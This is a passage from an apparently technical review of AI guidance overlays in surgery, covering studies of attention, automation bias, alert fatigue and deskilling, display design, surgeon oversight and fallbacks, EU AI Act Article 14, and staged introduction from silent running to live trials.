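This is a large improvement, but the test favoured the overlay. If the correct answers followed from the alert zone, as the design suggests, the overlay nearly displayed them. The result would then show that trainees can use a marked zone, but not that the zone prevents injuries. Both groups also saw the unaided clips first, so practice may have contributed. The team excluded moderate and severe inflammation, relied on one expert for the reference labels, and didn't measure response time or confidence. Trainees still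 gave five wrong answers about the cut with the overlay on, and the team didn't report whether the overlay had misled them.

Endo, Tokuyasu and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks*, showed surgeons each clip twice, first without the AI's marks and then with them. The participants were four beginners, with fewer than 50 gallbladder removals each, and four board-certified experts. They watched 20-second clips from 20 operations at other hospitals and drew where they thought the main bile duct and the cystic duct ran beneath the surface. They could revise their drawings on the second viewing. Four outside surgeons judged how each revision would affect the safety of the first cut.

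| Effect of seeing the overlay | Answers | Share of all 160 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 117 | 73.1% |
| Changed, judged safer | 30 | 18.8% |
| Changed, judged not to affect the first cut | 12 | 7.5% |
| Changed, judged more dangerous | 1 | 0.6% |

Surgeons changed 26.9% of their answers, and 70% of those changes were judged safer. Most of the neutral changes concerned the width of the main duct or how far it extended towards the bowel. The one dangerous change came from a beginner, who moved one edge of the main duct away from the gallbladder. One dangerous change in 160 answers is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, even if the answers were independent.

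The judges counted a change as safer if it placed the main duct closer to the gallbladder, whether or not this was more accurate, because the surgeon would then cut further from the real duct. An overlay that always drew the duct too close to the gallbladder would do well on this measure. The overlay's accuracy was low, with Dice scores of 0.53 for the main duct and 0.21 for the cystic duct on the developers' test images. The study also had no group that watched the clip again without the overlay, so some surgeons may have changed their answers just because they had a second look.

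### What surgeons miss while using guidance

People who concentrate on one task often fail to notice something unexpected in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013), in *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, tested whether surgical overlays worsen this effect. They asked 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees to steer a camera to a target in a model of the sinuses. Fifteen saw an overlay that outlined hidden structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves, and 17 saw the ordinary view without it. The researchers had placed a loose screw in the model and draped an optic nerve into the sinus without telling the participants.

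The overlay group steered more accurately, but 14 of the 15 missed both the screw and the nerve, compared with 5 of the 17 with the ordinary view. Hults and colleagues describe three later experiments, and the table lists how many people missed the unexpected item in each.

| Experiment | Unexpected item | Display | Missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon's first, 32 surgeons and trainees | Screw and nerve | Ordinary view | 5 of 17 missed both |
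| | | Overlay | 14 of 15 missed both |
| Dixon's second, 50 surgeons and trainees | Screw | Guidance on a second monitor | 10 of 25 |
| | | Overlay | 17 of 25 |
| Marcus and colleagues, 50 students and junior doctors | Surgical clip | No guidance | 1 of 10 |
| | | Guidance on a separate screen | 6 of 10 |
| | | Wire-mesh overlay | 6 of 10 |
| | | Overlay on demand | 6 of 10 |
| | | Solid overlay | 8 of 10 |
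| Hughes-Hallett and colleagues, 73 surgeons and trainees | Swab at the edge of the picture | No overlay | 17 of 24 |
| | | Wireframe overlay | 17 of 24 |
| | | Solid overlay | 20 of 25 |

The last experiment found no clear effect of the overlay, but it did find an effect of mental load. Of the 39 people who had to count instrument movements, 36 missed the swab, compared with 18 of the 34 who only watched. One explanation is that the earlier overlays did harm by adding work, since their users also had to keep tracked instruments in view of a camera. But participants in the last experiment watched a video and didn't need to use the overlay, so the experiment is a weak test of whether guidance draws attention away from everything else.

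Hults and colleagues criticise the experiments that used two unexpected items, because someone who spots the first may start looking for others. This problem affects the separate counts for the screw and the nerve, but not the comparison of people who missed both. Hults and colleagues also point out that Dixon's papers don't make clear which of several increasingly specific questions determined whether someone counted as having noticed an item.

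They argue that in a valid test, the item must be completely unexpected, people must be able to do the main task without seeing it, and the researchers must measure noticing directly. Because the item must be unexpected, each person can take the test only once, so the test needs many participants. Researchers would need about 95 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the share who notice the item. The groups in these experiments had between 10 and 25 people.

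The difference in the first experiment is too large to dismiss as chance. A test of the gallbladder overlay should use an unexpected item that matters in that operation, such as bleeding at the edge of the picture or a second duct outside the outline.

### Automation bias and false reassurance

An overlay can also mislead surgeons through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. A surgeon might follow an outline on the wrong duct, or be reassured by the absence of an outline and stop looking. A test that shows surgeons only misplaced outlines won't detect this false reassurance.

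There is little surgical evidence on either error. Neither gallbladder experiment included deliberately wrong guidance, and Cosma and colleagues note that these results don't come from comparisons made during live surgery. The beginner's dangerous change in the study by Endo and colleagues could reflect automation bias, but the researchers couldn't identify its cause.

Studies of medical images give more reason for concern. In the work Sánchez reviews, readers became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another experiment, doctors trained in how AI works were still misled by wrong advice, so training alone may not solve the problem. Sánchez treats this evidence as preliminary because the studies were small or had weak designs.

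AI guidance may falsely reassure surgeons even when it produces no output. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a mammography experiment in which readers found fewer cancers when they merely expected AI support. Surgeons can gather more evidence than someone reading a fixed image, for example by pulling the gallbladder in another direction. This may protect them if they still choose to do it, so researchers should record whether surgeons make these checks as well as whether their final answer is right.

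Social pressure is another possible cause. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that agreeing with the AI can feel less risky than having to defend overruling it. An anonymous video test would not capture this pressure, particularly for a trainee whose supervisor can see the same screen.

### Alert fatigue

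Users who receive many needless warnings may start to ignore the real ones. In surgery this is mostly a predicted risk, because live studies of gallbladder software haven't consistently reported how often warnings appeared.

The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera while software draws boxes around possible polyps. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report that some doctors found the software's sound especially disturbing. The boxes bothered doctors less, although false ones could be tiring.

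A test with equal numbers of real and false warnings can't measure alert fatigue, because the warnings are right too often. Suppose a system gives two false warnings per operation and a real danger arises in one operation in 50. The surgeon would then get about 100 false warnings for every real one. To test how surgeons respond to that mix, researchers need to run long sessions in which real warnings are rare and compare responses at the beginning and end. Even a full day on a simulator can't show whether a surgeon might learn to ignore the system over months.

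### Loss of skill

Surgeons who rely on guidance for months may also get worse at operating without it, but surgical studies have mostly examined learning. Cosma and colleagues describe a randomised study of 18 surgeons in which coaching with AI improved their ratings and how often they achieved the critical view of safety. This doesn't show what happens when surgeons lose live guidance they are used to.

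The best-known evidence of skill loss is the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and switched it on or off by date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the software's introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of these unaided examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

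Because patients weren't randomised between the two periods, other changes could explain the fall. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. This could have changed the workload and the mix of patients. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases. In the Science Media Centre's article, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London questions whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months. He suggests their habits may have changed instead.

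Results from the days with AI add to the doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, more than on days without AI but less than before its introduction. If the software helped and nothing else had changed, detection with it should have been at least as high as before. The lower detection on both kinds of day could be due to a different mix of patients or to a general drop in vigilance that the software only partly made up for, and the study can't separate the two.

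Pedersen and colleagues found no clear loss of skill in a prospective Norwegian trial of 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

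These results don't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio extends down to 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden some harm. The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. A surgeon whose overlay fails during an operation is more like the Polish doctors.

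Other colonoscopy studies are more reassuring. In a study by Okumura and colleagues, discussed in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use, although experience gained over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees taught with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six people.

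van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, distinguish automation bias from a shift of effort to other tasks. They consider the shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI fails, and recommend regular practice with it switched off. In a published reply, the Polish team called its own study hypothesis-generating. A stronger test for surgery would randomly assign surgeons to periods with and without the overlay, and measure their unaided decisions before, during and after.

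### Choosing a display

Most display choices rest on opinion or on very small experiments. *Enhanced Surgeons*, a 2023 paper on guidance for keyhole surgery, says that well-designed clinical studies of overlays reveal little about how best to draw them.

| Choice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Main view or separate view | Several comparisons, with mixed results |
| Outline or filled region | Two small comparisons |
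| Continuous or on demand | One comparison with ten people per group |
| Ways of showing uncertainty | Opinion and developers' own choices |
| Colours and sounds | Opinion and users' comments |

The best comparison of guidance in the main view with guidance in a separate view is *Perfect registration leads to imperfect performance* (2019). Thirty-six experienced surgeons each removed a gallbladder on a simulator. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do three more operations with a perfectly aligned overlay, an unaligned guide beside the operative view, or no guidance. Both kinds of guidance reduced perforations and serious complications, but the guide beside the view reduced them more. Surgeons also found the overlay more distracting and took longer to dissect around the cystic duct with it. Since the overlay was perfectly aligned, misplacement can't explain these disadvantages.

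*Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery*, a review of headsets, draws on this trial to suggest placing guidance near the surgical view instead of on it. Dixon's second experiment supports this, because fewer people missed the screw when the guidance was on a second monitor. But in the experiment by Marcus and colleagues, the separate screen did no better than the wire-mesh overlay. *Integrating augmented reality virtual patients into healthcare training* describes another experiment in which people outlined a brain tumour faster and shifted their attention less with an overlay than with a separate navigation monitor.

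These results can all be right, since a separate screen makes the surgeon look away, while an overlay can draw attention away from the tissue. They may not apply to AI outlines of visible ducts, because the guidance tested mainly showed anatomy below the surface. Developers should test the same AI output both on a separate screen and as an overlay.

The evidence comparing outlines with filled regions is weaker. In both experiments that compared them, slightly fewer people missed the unexpected item with a wireframe than with a solid overlay (6 versus 8, and 17 versus 20), but differences this small could easily be chance. Outlines also cover less tissue, which is a practical reason to prefer them.

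On-demand guidance keeps the view clear, but a surgeon who is confidently wrong, like most of those in the series by Way and colleagues, has no reason to ask for it. The experiment by Marcus and colleagues can't show whether on-demand display protects attention, because its on-demand overlay also differed in style from the continuous ones. Showing guidance automatically at a few set moments might be a good compromise, but it also needs testing.

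The colours in a display can easily mislead surgeons. Sonoda and colleagues coloured their alert zone green, which many surgeons would associate with safety. The trainees did well with it on short video clips, but a surgeon under pressure might forget what the colour means.

Showing uncertainty is harder still. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend displays that reveal it, but don't compare ways of doing so. Endo and colleagues made the AI's marks stronger or fainter according to its confidence:

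display strength = 0.75 × probability + 0.25

They call this quantity "transparency" but presumably mean opacity, since otherwise the most confident marks would be the faintest. They chose the two constants from experience and didn't test whether surgeons understood the shading. Researchers could test this by asking surgeons how likely each mark is to be right and comparing their answers with the model's accuracy.

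Fading uncertain marks could also defeat the purpose of a warning. Under this formula, a mark at the invented overlay's 2% threshold would have a strength of only 0.265, and the surgeon could easily overlook it. Hazard warnings should all be equally easy to see, and the display should show the model's confidence another way, such as with a dashed line.

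## Giving the surgeon effective oversight and a safe fallback

Even with a well-designed display, some wrong guidance will reach the surgeon. Having the surgeon make the final decision may not be enough to keep the system safe, although this is a common defence. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes one speaker's warning that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it.

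The protection surgeon oversight provides depends on how many errors surgeons catch. Suppose a model outlines the wrong duct in 1% of operations and surgeons notice half of these errors. The error would then go unnoticed in 0.5% of operations, which is higher than the current rate of major bile duct injury (about 0.15–0.36%). Many of those errors would do no harm, but the surgeon's check alone can't make an unreliable overlay safe.

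### What a surgeon needs to catch an error

The surgeon needs independent evidence, enough time, knowledge of the AI system's limits, the authority to disregard its guidance, and a way to continue without it. If any of these is missing, leaving the final decision to the surgeon offers little protection.

A surgeon who checks an outline against the image the model analysed gains no independent evidence. If the surgeon mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct, the model may make the same mistake because it learned from surgeons' labels. Their agreement would then feel like confirmation even though both errors have the same cause. Fluorescent dye or an X-ray of the bile ducts would give the surgeon more information.

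Eye surgery is the clearest example of a surgeon having too little time to act on a warning. *Comparison of Reaction Response Time between Hand and Foot Controlled Devices* describes operations in which a foot pedal controls the suction of a small cutter. If the cutter sucks in the retina, the surgeon has to release the pedal quickly to prevent a hole or detachment. If a warning appeared only after the retina had entered the cutter, the surgeon would still be in charge but would not have time to prevent the damage.

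The surgeon also has to know where the system is unreliable. For *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*, Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues interviewed 20 surgeons, trainees, nurses and engineers about the safe-zone model GoNoGoNet. One surgeon wanted to know what data the developers used to train the algorithm and how they validated it. Without that information, a surgeon may rely on an overlay in a severely inflamed case, unaware that the developers excluded such cases from their tests.

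Someone who spots an error in the AI's guidance may still lack the authority, in practice, to override it. A trainee may see that an outline doesn't fit the anatomy, but the supervisor may point at the screen and say "carry on". A hospital puts similar pressure on senior surgeons if it requires a written explanation whenever they ignore a warning but not when they follow one.

A surgeon can't safely reject guidance without another way to finish the operation. In knee surgery, for example, a scan-based overlay might lose tracking just before the surgeon drills the bone tunnel. If the ordinary drill guide isn't in the room, the surgeon has to wait, improvise or trust a doubtful overlay.

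### An alert 10 mm from the duct

Suppose an instrument is moving towards a duct at 10 mm/s and triggers an alert when it is 10 mm away. It will reach the duct in 1,000 ms. The system takes 200 ms to process and display the image, and a filter that waits for five detections in a row adds 160 ms:

1,000 − 200 − 160 = 640 ms

*Smart Sensing and Adaptive Reasoning for Enabling Industrial Robots* cites average human reaction times for three kinds of signal. The table shows how much of the 640 ms is left after subtracting each one.

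| Signal | Average reaction time | Time left | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 250 ms | 390 ms | 3.9 mm |
| Sound | 170 ms | 470 ms | 4.7 mm |
| Touch | 150 ms | 490 ms | 4.9 mm |

These margins are too optimistic, because a reaction time ends when the person begins to respond. The surgeon also has to work out what the alert refers to, decide whether to believe it and bring the instrument to a stop. If all this takes one second, the instrument reaches the duct 360 ms too early. The alert would have to trigger at least 13.6 mm away:

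10 mm/s × (0.20 + 0.16 + 1.00) s = 13.6 mm

The margin also depends on the instrument's speed and the duct's position. At 20 mm/s, only 140 ms remain after the system's delays, which is less than any of the average reaction times. At 10 mm/s, 440 ms remain if the duct is 2 mm closer than the system calculated.

Changing the type of signal helps only a little. In *Haptic Feedback Reduces Telesurgery Operators’ Reaction Times Compared to Conventional Stimulation*, adding touch to a visual signal shortened reactions by 40 ms (95% CI 32 to 48), but touch had no advantage over sound. At 10 mm/s, 40 ms corresponds to 0.4 mm of movement. Halving the system's delay would save 100 ms, without adding a sound that staff might find disturbing.

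Developers should measure the full response on a simulator, from when the hazard appears to when the instrument stops, and set the alert distance for slow responses rather than average ones. If that distance is so large that the alert sounds throughout normal dissection, the alert can't serve as a last-moment safeguard. The system could instead prompt the surgeon to check the anatomy before dissecting near the duct.

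### When the guidance fails

The table gives controls for the main types of failure. The 200 ms limit comes from the timing requirement for the invented gallbladder overlay.

| Problem | What the system should do | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| The guidance computer loses the video | Remove all marks, show "no guidance" and keep the direct camera picture on the main monitor | Continue with the plain view, or stop if the camera itself has failed |
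| The overlay freezes | Use a separate program to remove any outline older than 200 ms | Hide the overlay until someone has restarted and checked the system |
| Smoke, blood or blur spoils the image | Withhold guidance and give the reason | Clear the smoke or clean the lens |
| The model's confidence is too low to assess the area | Show "no guidance", not a faint outline | Change the view or get other evidence |
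| A scan-based system loses tracking | Remove the anatomical model at once instead of leaving it in its last position | Check the reference frame, register again if it has moved, and repeat the landmark check |
| The surgeon disagrees with the guidance | Let the surgeon hide it, and log the time | Stop dissecting there and re-examine the anatomy |

After a failure, the system should wait for a few seconds of usable images before it shows guidance again. Otherwise the "no guidance" notice could flicker on and off as smoke drifts across the view.

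An empty screen is dangerous because the surgeon can't tell whether the system found no hazard, couldn't assess the image, crashed, or was switched off. Suppose the screen is empty at 1,000 moments during dissection near the duct. At 800 of them, the system has assessed the image and missed a duct in 1%, or 8. At the other 200, it has made no assessment, and a duct is present in 10%, or 20. A duct is therefore present at 2.8% of the moments when the screen is empty, almost three times the 1% rate when the system has assessed the image. In 20 of those 28 cases, the system had made no assessment.

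The display needs a sign that the system is running, such as a status light that goes out when new results stop arriving. The light must not be green or labelled "clear", because it shows only that the software is analysing images, and the model can still miss a duct while the light is on.

The surgeon also needs a picture that doesn't depend on the software. The simplest design splits the camera's signal, with one cable to the main monitor and another to the guidance computer, which has its own screen. The engineers interviewed by Lia and colleagues liked having a second display for equipment that won't connect directly, but participants warned that it takes up space and is awkward to move.

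If the guidance has to appear in the main view, a hardware switch should return the monitor to the camera's direct signal whenever the computer stops responding or loses power. Engineers should test this by cutting the computer's power during a simulated dissection, because closing the program from a menu doesn't reproduce a crash. Switching views can also make a moving instrument seem to jump. If the processed view was 100 ms late, an instrument moving at 20 mm/s will seem to jump 2 mm, so the surgeon should pause until the picture settles.

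### Duties before, during and after the operation

The division of work below is one workable arrangement, based on the roles that staff described to Lia and colleagues. Nurses expected to set up the equipment and deal with the first signs of trouble, while engineers handled harder faults.

| Person | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Confirms that the patient and operation fall within the intended use, and states the plan for working without guidance | Identifies the anatomy, and decides whether to use or hide the overlay | Records disagreements and any effect on the operation |
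| Assistant or trainee | Practises hiding the overlay | Says so when the overlay and the anatomy don't match | Adds anything the surgeon missed |
| Circulating nurse | Connects the system, and checks the status light and the plain video | Watches the status light and announces any loss of guidance | Notes faults and when they occurred |
| Biomedical engineer | Checks the software version, camera settings and backup switch | Responds to calls for help | Saves the logs and investigates faults |

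One named person should watch the system's status, because a surgeon who is concentrating on the tissue may not notice a small light go out. This matters more in robotic surgery, where the surgeon sits at a console away from the patient. In *Robotic Surgery from a Gynaecological Oncology Perspective*, 49 of 152 surveyed surgeons and trainees (32%) agreed that robotic surgery had made them less aware of what was going on than laparoscopic surgery did. Those with more robotic experience were less likely to agree. If the named person is a circulating nurse, who sometimes has to leave the room, the team should also agree who takes over.

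The surgeon must be able to hide the overlay in one step without breaking sterility, for example with a foot pedal or a button on the camera. A spoken request to the nurse can serve as a backup. While the overlay is hidden, the screen should show a small "guidance hidden" notice, because someone who looks up a minute later could otherwise take the unmarked image as reassuring.

The surgeon should stop and check whenever the system marks a hazard the surgeon doesn't see, or the surgeon suspects one the system hasn't marked. A warning from the system can then add a check, but the absence of a warning never cancels one. If the system marks two hazards needlessly per operation and each takes 30 seconds to resolve, this adds a minute.

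If the surgeon still can't tell which duct is which after a second look, they should ask a colleague or get an X-ray of the bile ducts. The colleague should name the structures from the plain video before seeing the overlay or hearing the first surgeon's opinion. One surgeon told Lia and colleagues that a trainee could operate from the screen with the overlay while the supervisor watched the plain video. The surgeon had teaching in mind, but this arrangement would also give the team someone whose judgement the overlay hadn't influenced.

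Sometimes the surgeon should change the operation. Severe inflammation, for example, can make it unsafe or impossible to achieve the critical view of safety (Cosma et al.). The surgeon may then remove only part of the gallbladder, switch to open surgery or stop. A good score from the software does not justify continuing with the original plan.

The team should always pause before the first clip, even when the surgeon feels sure, because most surgeons in Way's series did not suspect a problem. The pause would catch some of these cases. *The second "time-out"* proposes a similar pause in long robotic operations, when the surgeon reconsiders whether to change approach or ask another surgeon.

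After the operation, the hospital should keep the plain video and a recording of what the screen showed, with matching timestamps. Reviewers need the plain video to judge the anatomy independently and the screen recording to see what the surgeon saw. The record should also include the software version, the periods without guidance, each warning the surgeon dismissed, and what happened after each one. Reporting serious incidents is a separate legal duty.

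### Training with examples of failure

Surgeons can't rely on experience to learn how a good system fails. If the overlay makes a dangerous error in 1% of operations, a surgeon who removes 50 gallbladders a year will encounter one about every two years, and may not recognise it. Training therefore has to deliberately show surgeons these failures.

A session could include clips of the model's real mistakes, such as an outline on the wrong duct, a duct with no outline in thin smoke, or a frozen outline that still fits because the tissue is hardly moving. The surgeon first names the anatomy without the overlay, then sees the overlay and decides whether to change the answer, and finally learns what the structure was. As in tests of the display, most of the clips should show correct guidance.

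The whole team should also practise responding to a failure on a simulator. The instructor freezes the overlay or cuts the computer's power without warning, and times how long the team takes to notice and return to the plain view.

Lia and colleagues suggest different training for each role. Surgeons would learn about the AI's training data, test results and limits, and what to do when it conflicts with their own judgement. Nurses would practise setting up the equipment outside the operating room and get quick-reference cards for common faults. Engineers would also be trained, but the manuscript still has the placeholder "XX" for the number of hours. The supplier would attend every case for the first two weeks, be available within minutes for the next two, and hold scheduled check-ins until week eight. The plan is sensible, but it is based on interviews, and nobody has yet shown that it prevents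 errors.

Good training can't make up for a misleading display. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, doctors trained in how AI works still followed wrong advice.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers, usually the manufacturers, to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider can build the safeguards into the product or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as appropriate, to:

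- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a safe state

For an overlay, a safe state would be live, plain video with a notice that guidance is off. A frozen picture would hardly qualify.

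The list covers the surgeon's knowledge, authority and means of stopping the system, but it doesn't mention time or independent evidence. A regulator could argue that oversight without them isn't "effective", so manufacturers would be unwise to treat the list as complete. The article does require two people to confirm a result separately, but only for certain biometric identification systems.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticise how the law divides responsibility for automation bias. The law focuses on providers, who must make awareness of the bias possible, and in their view it doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. A surgeon who knows about automation bias may still accept a wrong outline when the display is persuasive and the operating list is running late.

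As of early December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set a start date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, including the medical device law. A surgical guidance system falls into this group if an outside body has to assess it before sale. Systems already on the market by the start date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

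Even the 2028 date may not hold for surgical guidance. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, but reach those in Section B mainly through each product's own law. The July amendment moved only machinery to Section B, but a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices there too. The German Medical Association (2026) wants legislators to drop that change or write the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the device law. Team-NB, which represents the bodies that assess devices, says the choice of section doesn't affect what developers must do because the requirements would have moved into the device law anyway, but this is true only if legislators move them.

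The European Parliament's health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Redacción Médica reported in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) that the full Parliament was due to vote later that month.

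### Who is responsible when the surgeon and the system disagree

The case for holding the surgeon responsible is that only the surgeon can move the tissue, order an X-ray or stop the operation. One surgeon told Lia and colleagues that surgeons "still bear the primary responsibility for the patient's outcome". A clear rule that the surgeon is responsible also discourages surgeons from blaming the software for a careless cut.

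The surgeon doesn't control everything needed for a sound decision. The manufacturer decides how the display behaves when it fails and which limits to disclose. The hospital decides who gets training and whether the ordinary equipment is in the room. If the surgeon takes all the blame, the manufacturer and hospital have little reason to fix problems in these areas.

Some staff in Lia's interviews thought AI would protect them in lawsuits, while others feared it would increase their liability. Both could be right. A surgeon who followed a wrong outline might argue that the device was approved, while one who dismissed a correct warning could have the recording of it used against them. If surgeons expect more blame for dismissing guidance than for following it, they have a reason to follow it even when they doubt it.

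In hindsight, a warning dismissed before an injury looks obviously right, but the surgeon may have seen a hundred false ones before it. Investigators should therefore review the system's whole record of warnings, not just the one that turned out to be right.

Lia and colleagues want policy to recognise the AI as an aid to the surgeon's decision. This would protect a surgeon's right to disregard it, but a manufacturer could also use the label to avoid responsibility for bad design. It would be fairer to ask what the surgeon needed but didn't have, and who could have provided it. If the overlay froze without a notice, the manufacturer is mainly at fault. If the hospital used the system in cases it wasn't meant for, or skipped the training, the hospital shares the blame. If the surgeon had a clear X-ray, time to read it and a working plain view, and still cut the wrong duct, the case against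 the surgeon is much stronger. Courts may divide liability differently, and the rules vary between countries.

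## Moving from silent running to live trials

Recordings and simulators can't show how a team behaves during a real operation, so the system eventually has to go into the operating room. It is safest to do this in stages, each giving the system a little more influence over what the surgeon does. The table sets out four stages for the invented gallbladder overlay. The criteria are illustrative and build on the earlier requirement sheet and timing limits.

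| Stage | What it can establish | Proceed if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Whether the system works on live video, and which errors it would have shown | It meets every limit on the sheet in consecutive operations | Missed hazards exceed the limit, or an outdated outline stays on screen |
| Small supervised use | Whether surgeons understand the display and cope when it fails | The team returns to the plain view without trouble, and surgeons still make their usual checks | A surgeon starts to clip or cut because of a wrong or missing outline |
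| Comparative trial | Whether guided operations go better than unguided ones | Blinded reviewers see less unsafe dissection, with no sign of extra injuries | Injuries in the guided group pass a limit fixed in advance |
| Wider use | Whether the benefit holds elsewhere, and whether rare harms appear | Results hold up as each new group of hospitals joins | Injuries or failures rise |

The manufacturer should write these criteria down before each stage begins. Otherwise, testing could easily move forward just because surgeons liked the system. A substantially changed model should go back to silent running, since the earlier results came from the old version.

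Few systems have moved far from silent running towards live trials. Cosma and colleagues searched the literature up to 15 August 2026 and classified 39 reports on AI for gallbladder surgery by the most advanced evidence in each.

| Most advanced evidence | Reports |
|---|---|
| Early experiment on recordings | 5 |
| Internal test on separate operations | 19 |
| Test on later operations or at other hospitals | 8 |
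| Live or silent use in the operating room | 6 |
| Follow-up after introduction into practice | 1 |
| Controlled evidence of benefit to patients | 0 |

None of the 39 reports compared injuries or other patient outcomes with and without AI in a controlled study. They have not shown a benefit to patients because they did not test for one this way.

### Which guideline applies when

IDEAL (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study) is a framework for introducing new surgical techniques. Lia and colleagues describe a version for surgical robots as "stage-gated", meaning that an innovation has to pass one stage before it enters the next. Small-scale supervised use of an overlay fits Development and Exploration, a comparative trial fits Assessment, and wider use fits Long-term study.

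DECIDE-AI is a checklist for reporting early clinical evaluations of AI that supports decisions, SPIRIT-AI is one for the protocols of randomised trials, and CONSORT-AI is one for their results. The two trial checklists cover details that an ordinary trial report might leave out, such as the software version, how the team handled poor-quality images, and what errors the system made.

None of these documents sets a pass mark. A study can follow its checklist and still be too small to support a decision, as the first example below shows.

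### Silent running

In silent running, the software analyses live video but the surgeon doesn't see the results, and so can't be misled by errors. This is the first test of the whole system, from the hospital's own camera to the finished overlay, on patients who were not selected for clear anatomy.

The best-known example is SurgFlow, a set of models that recognise the phase of a gallbladder removal, locate instruments, outline anatomy and assess the critical view of safety. Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, ran it during three operations in Strasbourg in November 2021. The computer received a second copy of the camera's signal, so a crash couldn't affect the surgeon's picture, and it ran the models at about 60 frames per second. The main outcome was the rate of malfunctions, defined as any problems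 that affected the live analysis, and none occurred. All three patients went home the same day without complications.

Three operations are enough to show that the equipment can work, but too few to give a useful estimate of how often it fails. With no malfunctions in three operations, the 95% confidence interval for the malfunction rate runs from 0% to 71%, because a 71% rate would still produce three clean operations 2.5% of the time (0.29³ ≈ 0.025). The team also judged the predictions high-quality by eye, without publishing a count of errors. The researchers later wrote in BJS Academy's *AI assistance in the operating room* that surgical AI wasn't ready for clinical use until people better understood how to fit its predictions into the surgeon's work.

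A silent run would have to be far larger to justify switching the overlay on. To meet the requirement sheet's limit on missed hazards alone, the software would need to complete about 300 operations without a miss in each grade of difficulty. Surgeons would also have to label the recordings afterwards without seeing the overlay. This labelling accounts for most of the cost, because the software can run in the background of operations that would take place anyway.

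The protocol must cover what happens if somebody watching the silent output sees a hazard marked where the surgeon is about to cut. Passing on the alert would expose the patient to untested guidance, and the run would no longer be silent. Saying nothing could be worse if the alert is right. The simplest solution is for nobody to see the output until the operation is over. Anyone who spots a danger on the plain video should speak up, as in any other operation.

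Silent running can't show how surgeons will respond to the overlay, and its accuracy figures may not hold in live use. A surgeon who sees an outline may hold the camera closer or pull the tissue differently to keep the outline steady, and the model then receives different images from those it received during silent running.

### The first live overlays

The first surgeons to use a live overlay should be experienced, and a colleague should watch the plain view. The J-SUMMIT studies in Japan are early examples of live use. They grew out of a landmark detector by Tokuyasu and colleagues, and according to Cosma and colleagues they displayed landmarks during 10 and then 20 gallbladder removals. In the first study, an outside committee graded how well the software had detected each landmark. For the second, the team added a model that recognises the phase of the operation, so that landmarks appeared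 only while the surgeon was preparing and dissecting the area around the cystic duct. This limits clutter on the screen, but the overlay now depends on both models being right.

Studies of this size can reveal common problems, such as a confusing colour or an awkward switch, but will probably miss rare ones. An error that happens in 1% of operations has only a 26% chance of appearing at least once in 30.

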